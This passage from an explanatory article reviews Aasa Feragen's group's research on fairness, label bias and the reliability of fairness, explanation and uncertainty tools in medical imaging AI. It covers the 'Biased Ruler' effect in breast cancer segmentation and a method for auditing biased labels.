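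In the strictest version, these numbers must carry no information about the patient's group. The model has to flag the same share of patients in every group, so a breast cancer model would flag the same share of men as women. Suppose 20% of group A and 5% of group B are sick, and the model flags a share *f* of each. Its error rate is at least the difference between *f* and 20% in group A, and between *f* and 5% in group B. Whatever *f* is, the two error rates add up to at least 15 percentage points, so even a model that could have diagnosed everyone correctly must make mistakes.

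A weaker version allows different disease rates but requires the numbers to look alike for sick patients in both groups, and for healthy patients in both groups. If sick patients in one group tend to have milder disease, the network must give the same numbers to mild cases in that group and severe cases in the other. It can do this only by processing the two groups' images differently, which is the unequal treatment the method was meant to prevent. If disease rates differ, the risk scores also can't be calibrated in both groups, except in degenerate cases.

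A third approach is to check whether the prediction would change if the patient's sex were different and everything else stayed the same. But sex affects body shape, organ size and how some diseases look, and it is unclear which of these should stay the same.

Petersen and colleagues conclude that blindness to traits such as sex is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness. Even if a patient's sex can be inferred from a network's numbers, the network might not use it to discriminate. The information may even help, for instance if the network learns gradual physical differences that suit patients who fall between the usual categories, though the researchers call this a "highly idealized view".

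Making a model blind to patients' sex is useful when the labels are biased, because a model that can't tell the sexes apart can't learn to copy doctors' under-diagnosis of one of them. The paper's preferred response is to look for the label bias itself, which is better when it works but often requires new diagnoses. It also recommends thorough testing across patient groups, because a model that can infer a patient's group can discriminate.

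### Which gaps matter

Developers who test this way still have to decide which differences to correct. In January 2023, Wang, Chaudhari and Davatzikos reported in *Bias in machine learning models can be significantly mitigated by careful training* that well-trained models for Alzheimer's disease, schizophrenia and autism generalised well across varied brain-scan data and did not necessarily suffer from bias. Feragen's group replied with a short letter in the same journal, PNAS.

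*Bias in context* (Holm, Petersen and colleagues, 2023) argues that equal performance on every measure may be impossible, and that better training is unlikely to remove a gap caused by poor data. It treats the question of which inequalities are unacceptable as an ethical one, so a developer who equalises AUC must explain why they chose AUC. The answer also depends on what the model is for, so the letter warns against fixed recommendations for fairness metrics. This is a more demanding version of the inaugural lecture's argument, because a developer who picks a measure has already taken a position in the ethical debate.

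In their *Reply to Holm et al.* (2023), Wang and colleagues say that their paper was already clear on these points and that they had used six measures, including AUC and several fairness metrics. This is a fair answer to the suggestion that they had equated bias with unequal AUC, but it leaves open which measure should take priority when they conflict.

Holm and colleagues use cardiovascular disease to show that the choice of which measure to equalise depends on context. They suggest that early screening might equalise sensitivity "in order to never miss a potential future stroke". False alarms matter more when doctors are deciding on an invasive follow-up procedure, so another measure, such as AUC, may be more appropriate. The contrast is sound, but equal sensitivity doesn't by itself prevent missed strokes. A screening programme would also need a minimum sensitivity for every group, as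 Mittelstadt and colleagues propose.

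## 2024 to 2026: whether the tools for checking AI can be trusted

Even after a developer decides which gap matters, their measurement of it can be wrong. According to Feragen's speaker biography, many responsible AI tools are AI systems too. Many explanation methods and uncertainty estimates do rely on models of their own. A fairness metric is only arithmetic, but it can still mislead because it is calculated as if the recorded labels were correct.

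### Two projects on tools that fail

Feragen leads two projects on this problem. One of them, Responsibly Uncertain (RespUncible), has a grant of 10,999,638 kroner from the Novo Nordisk Foundation. According to the foundation's project page, the EU's AI Act will probably bring explanations and fairness methods into widespread use, yet researchers rarely ask how reliable these methods are. The project aims to show how they fail and to link the failures to uncertainty in the underlying model. A hospital could then tell when an explanation is likely to be wrong and avoid using the tool in those cases.

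The page gives no dates. The Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Awarded Projects* doesn't list RespUncible among the grants for 2023, and the project description calls the AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, "upcoming". An award in 2024 would fit both facts, but neither page confirms it.

In a hypothetical example, a developer trains the same network five times, each time on a different random sample of patients. All five versions give one patient a risk score of about 60%, but the explanation method highlights the heart in two of them and a corner of the image in the other three. A doctor should not rely on the explanation, because it changes between versions even though the score is stable.

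The second project, *Measuring the reliability of trustworthy healthcare AI for mental health risk prediction*, continues the group's 2021 work on unreliable diagnoses of depression. Ganz is again a partner. The project page describes two ways the tools can make matters worse.

The first concerns explanations. In a variant of the earlier example of missed diagnoses, men are the under-diagnosed group, so a woman and a man with the same true risk of 50% get scores of 45% and 35%. An explanation method correctly shows that being male lowers the model's score by ten points. Anyone who takes this for a fact about depression will wrongly conclude that men are less prone to it.

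The other danger is that a fairness correction increases the bias. In this invented example, a model treats 1,000 women and 1,000 men exactly alike, but doctors have diagnosed far fewer of the depressed men:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed | 100 | 100 |
| Depressed, with a diagnosis on file | 90 | 50 |
| Depressed and flagged | 80 | 80 |
| Healthy but flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Flagged, with no diagnosis on file | 98 | 130 |
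| Measured false positive rate | 10.8% | 13.7% |

The model finds 40 of the 50 depressed men whom the doctors missed, and each of these 40 counts as a false positive. If a developer raises the threshold for men to equalise the measured false positive rates, the model will miss more depressed men, a group that doctors already overlook.

In *Medicine After Death*, Akintande, Bigdeli and Feragen (2025) tested whether such failures happen with real labels, though not with patient data. They used COMPAS, a much-studied dataset about defendants in the United States, because it has two sets of labels. One is known to be highly biased, and researchers widely accept the other as a proxy for the real outcome. According to the abstract, the biased labels led to a wrong diagnosis of the model's unfairness and to wrong corrections. The features that explanation methods identified as important also depended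 on which labels the model had learned from.

The abstract concludes that using these tools under label bias is "ineffective at solving the problem", which is a strong conclusion to draw from one criminal justice dataset. The better labels are still a proxy, so the experiment can show that the tools' outputs depend on the labels, but not exactly how far those outputs are from the truth. The depression project's page gives no results yet.

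*Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) presents a tool meant to show whether a model uses a piece of information or merely has access to it. The researchers validated the tool before applying it to an ultrasound model that predicts preterm birth. The model turns each image into 252 numbers and weights them to make its prediction. The researchers also used these numbers to predict other things, such as the type of scanner, and compared the weights with those for preterm birth. Similar weights suggest that the model relies on the same features for both tasks.

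The similarity was weak for scanner type and moderate for cervix length, the standard clinical sign of risk. It was also moderate for pixel spacing, a property of the image rather than the patient. The model may need pixel spacing to estimate real lengths, or it may be using the spacing as a shortcut, and even with a validated tool, it takes someone with medical knowledge to determine which.

### What an uncertainty estimate can tell a doctor

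In DTU Compute's *DTU researchers aim to make AI less overconfident* (2025), Feragen's colleague Jes Frellsen says that AI models make mistakes and "must be able to calculate and clearly express that uncertainty". Frellsen's example is a chatbot whose medical answers sound convincing whether or not they are right.

A diagnostic model's risk score expresses one kind of uncertainty. An uncertainty estimate shows another, which is how firm that score is, for instance whether the range around a score of 30% is 25% to 35% or 5% to 70%. The two kinds call for different responses. If the score is near 50% because the image is blurred, a sharper image may help. A wide range often means that the training data contained few similar patients, so it makes more sense to ask a radiologist than to run the same model on another scan.

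The estimate can't reveal an error that runs through all the labels. If the developer retrained the model on a hundred different samples, the man with a true depression risk of 50% would still score about 35% each time, because every sample contains the same missed diagnoses. The range might run from 34% to 36%, which is narrow enough to give a doctor good reason to trust the score.

This limits what RespUncible can achieve. The model's uncertainty may well predict when an explanation is unstable, but it won't by itself reveal the failures that the depression project studies. Feragen also supervises a doctoral project on uncertainty quantification for responsible AI diagnostics, which DTU lists as running from September 2025 to August 2028.

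### The "Biased Ruler"

Label bias is easier to see in segmentation, because one can compare two outlines directly. Researchers usually score an outline with the Dice measure:

Dice = 2 × overlap ÷ (area of the model's outline + area of the label)

A score of 1 means a perfect match with the label. Suppose a lesion covers 100 pixels and the label covers only 80 of them. A model that outlines the whole lesion scores 2 × 80 ÷ (100 + 80) = 0.89. A model that copies the label scores 1.0, so a developer who chooses by score will pick the model that misses a fifth of the lesion.

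In *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025) call this the "Biased Ruler" effect and measure it on MRI scans of breast cancer. Aditya Parikh is a doctoral student whom Feragen and Sneha Das supervise. The dataset, MAMA-MIA, covers 1,506 patients and has two outlines of each tumour, one from a group of 16 expert radiologists and one from nnU-Net, a standard segmentation program. The researchers treated the experts' outlines as the truth.

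The automatic outlines were worse for younger patients. Outlines for patients aged 40 or under reached a Dice score above 0.8 about 70% as often as those for patients aged 55 or over. But age explained only 1% of the variation in scores, so scores varied far more among patients of the same age than between age groups.

The researchers then trained their own models on 349 patients from each of three age groups. These are the average Dice scores for the youngest and oldest:

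| Outlines used for training | Outlines used for scoring | Young | Older | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' | Experts' | 0.730 | 0.770 | 0.040 |
| Experts' | Automatic | 0.694 | 0.750 | 0.056 |
| Experts', some replaced for the young | Experts' | 0.732 | 0.774 | 0.042 |
| Experts', some replaced for the older | Experts' | 0.730 | 0.787 | 0.057 |
| Experts', same mix of easy and hard cases at each age | Experts' | 0.732 | 0.768 | 0.036 |
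| Automatic | Experts' | 0.680 | 0.746 | 0.066 |

The top two rows show the same model. Scoring it against the automatic outlines makes the gap look 40% larger than it is. The paper warns that scoring against biased outlines could hide poor results for younger patients, and the lesion example shows how, but in this experiment it exaggerated the gap.

The bottom row, which matters more for patients, shows that training on the automatic outlines widened the real gap by 66%. Developers increasingly train on automatic outlines because radiologists' time is expensive. This result suggests that doing so can pass one model's weakness on to the next and make it worse.

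The paper is less convincing about why the gap exists. To test whether label quality was the cause, the researchers replaced some of the experts' outlines with automatic ones, first for the young and then for the older patients. They report that the gap "remained stable", but it rose from 0.040 to 0.057 when they replaced outlines for the older patients, about the same increase that they treat as important when it comes from the ruler. The test's design was also weak, because they replaced an outline only where two experts had rated the automatic one "Good" and it closely matched the original, so the labels hardly changed.

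Next they gave every age group the same mix of 143 easy and 206 hard cases, and the gap barely changed. They conclude that tumours in younger patients are qualitatively harder to segment. This may be right, since dense breast tissue can obscure a tumour's edge. The younger patients' tumours were also 66% larger on average and varied more in size, though larger tumours usually get higher Dice scores because errors at the edge make up a smaller share of the tumour.

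But dense tissue makes outlining harder for radiologists too. If their outlines are less accurate for younger women, part of the remaining gap is label bias, which no experiment in this study could detect because the outlines serve as the truth throughout. Feragen's group had already seen an anatomical explanation for a gap fail when they compared two X-ray collections, but this study has only one collection and can't make a similar comparison.

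### Looking for label bias without correct labels

Most hospitals and developers have no second, better set of outlines. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (Parikh, Frank and colleagues, 2026), which Feragen co-wrote, proposes a way to look for label bias using only the existing labels. The researchers train a model on part of the data, use it to outline the remaining images, and repeat this until every image has been outlined by a model that wasn't trained on it. They count a pixel as a suspected error when the model confidently disagrees with its label. They then compare the rate of suspected errors between groups and check whether the labels tend to be too small or too large.

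Their main test used 30,000 pictures of faces. They left the men's labels unchanged and shrank a chosen share of the women's. They measured overlap here by IoU, the area two outlines share divided by the total area they cover. With half the women's labels shrunk, the gap between men and women appeared to be 11.4 percentage points but was really 5.5. With three quarters shrunk, the apparent gap fell slightly to 10.0 points, while the real gap grew to 17.0.

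The lesion example suggests why. While full-size labels are still common, the model draws many correct outlines and scores lower wherever the label is too small. Once most labels are too small, it learns to draw small outlines, which score well against those labels.

The new audit did better. The rate of suspected errors for women rose from 3.1% with intact labels to 9.3% when the researchers shrank a quarter of the women's labels and 15.0% when they shrank half, while the rate for men stayed around 3%. The audit also identified the women's labels as too small. But the signal weakened when the researchers shrank all of the women's labels, since the model then had no correct examples of women to learn from. Confidence can therefore help expose label bias, but not in the most severe cases, where too few good labels remain.

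The audit also does not reliably distinguish bad labels from hard images. In a set of 2,394 skin lesion images, it estimated the error rate at 13.9% for lighter skin and 27.2% for darker skin before the researchers altered anything. They attribute the gap to existing differences in image difficulty or outlining style. A developer would need to know which, because better labels won't help if the lesions are harder to see.

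To correct the bias, the researchers had the model learn each group's outlining style separately, then outline everyone in the style of the group with better labels. When half the women's labels had been shrunk, this cut the real gap from 5.5 points to 0.5 and improved the overall result. When all of them had been shrunk, the gap fell from 21.0 to 8.9. Standard fairness methods barely changed the gap in the face data. In the skin data, they narrowed it from 19.6 points to between 13 and 14 but lowered overall performance, while the new method narrowed it to 6.7 and raised overall performance.

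The method depends on choosing the right group as the model for the others. The automatic version picks the group the network learns most easily, which may just be the one with clearer images. The researchers recommend an expert check first. If every group's labels are biased, the method will reproduce the bias. The medical evidence is also limited so far, since two of the three main tests used faces and laboratory cells. Linus Juni, Feragen and Parikh have since studied the question in outlines of the neck vertebrae, in a 2026 workshop paper.

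### Reports that match on the wrong words

A similar problem arises with models that write radiology reports. Developers often score a model's report by how many words it shares with the radiologist's. Most reports consist largely of stock phrases about a normal heart and clear lungs, so a model that always writes these phrases will match most of the words even when it leaves out an important one, such as "nodule".

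Parikh, Feragen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What VLMs Don't Say*, call this "template collapse". According to the abstract, a high word-overlap score can hide it. They propose checking how varied the vocabulary is and measuring how the links between clinical words and patient groups differ between real and generated reports. When a model always chose the most likely next word, it lost many clinical terms. Picking at random among likely words made the reports more varied but risked introducing new bias.

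Other researchers have reached a similar view of the metrics. *CTest-Metric* (2026) tests eight common metrics on CT reports from seven language models, and says the field relies on inconsistent metrics that lead developers to choose the wrong models.

### From lab to clinic

On 5 November 2025, Feragen spoke at the Digital Tech Summit about moving AI from the laboratory into healthcare, in a talk presented by IDA. The summit's blurb says that many technologies are "mature and ready for use" but that there are many barriers between pilot project and full use. The wording is the organiser's, so it doesn't show that Feragen considers the technology mature. Her group's paper on the biased ruler, from the same month, gives a reason for caution, since a hospital can't easily tell whether a model is ready if the test labels are wrong.

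Feragen also co-wrote two publications in 2025 that cover the subject in more detail, both with large international groups. The FUTURE-AI guideline, in the medical journal BMJ, organises its recommendations under six principles: fairness, universality, traceability, usability, robustness and explainability. To show that a model meets the fairness or explainability principle, a developer needs the tools whose reliability RespUncible questions. *In the Picture*, a review of medical image datasets, proposes a continuously updated record of what researchers discover about a dataset after its release. For example, a developer who downloads the NIH X-rays today may not know that models use the chest drains in them as a shortcut.

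There is a good case for reporting results by group even with flawed metrics. In the breast cancer study, the biased measurements misstated the size of the gap but correctly showed that younger patients fared worse. In the face data, too, the distorted figures identified women as the worse-served group. An overall average alone would have revealed neither gap. Waiting for perfect labels could also become an excuse for never checking, particularly in psychiatry, where they may not exist.

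But flawed labels can also create a gap. *Who Decides if AI is Fair?* reports that speech recognition systems in India seemed to perform differently for urban and rural speakers, but the difference disappeared once the researchers cleaned the labels. D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), with a colleague at New York University, warn of the opposite error, in which testing against a biased proxy masks serious unfairness.

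So reporting results by group is better than not reporting them, if people treat a gap as a reason to investigate. Adjusting a model until the gap closes, or taking a small gap as proof of fairness, is much riskier. In the face data, a developer tracking the measured gap would have seen it shrink from 11.4 to 10.0 points while the real gap tripled. A modest number of carefully checked labels from each group would have revealed this, and Parikh and colleagues recommend using such a set to confirm their audit's findings.
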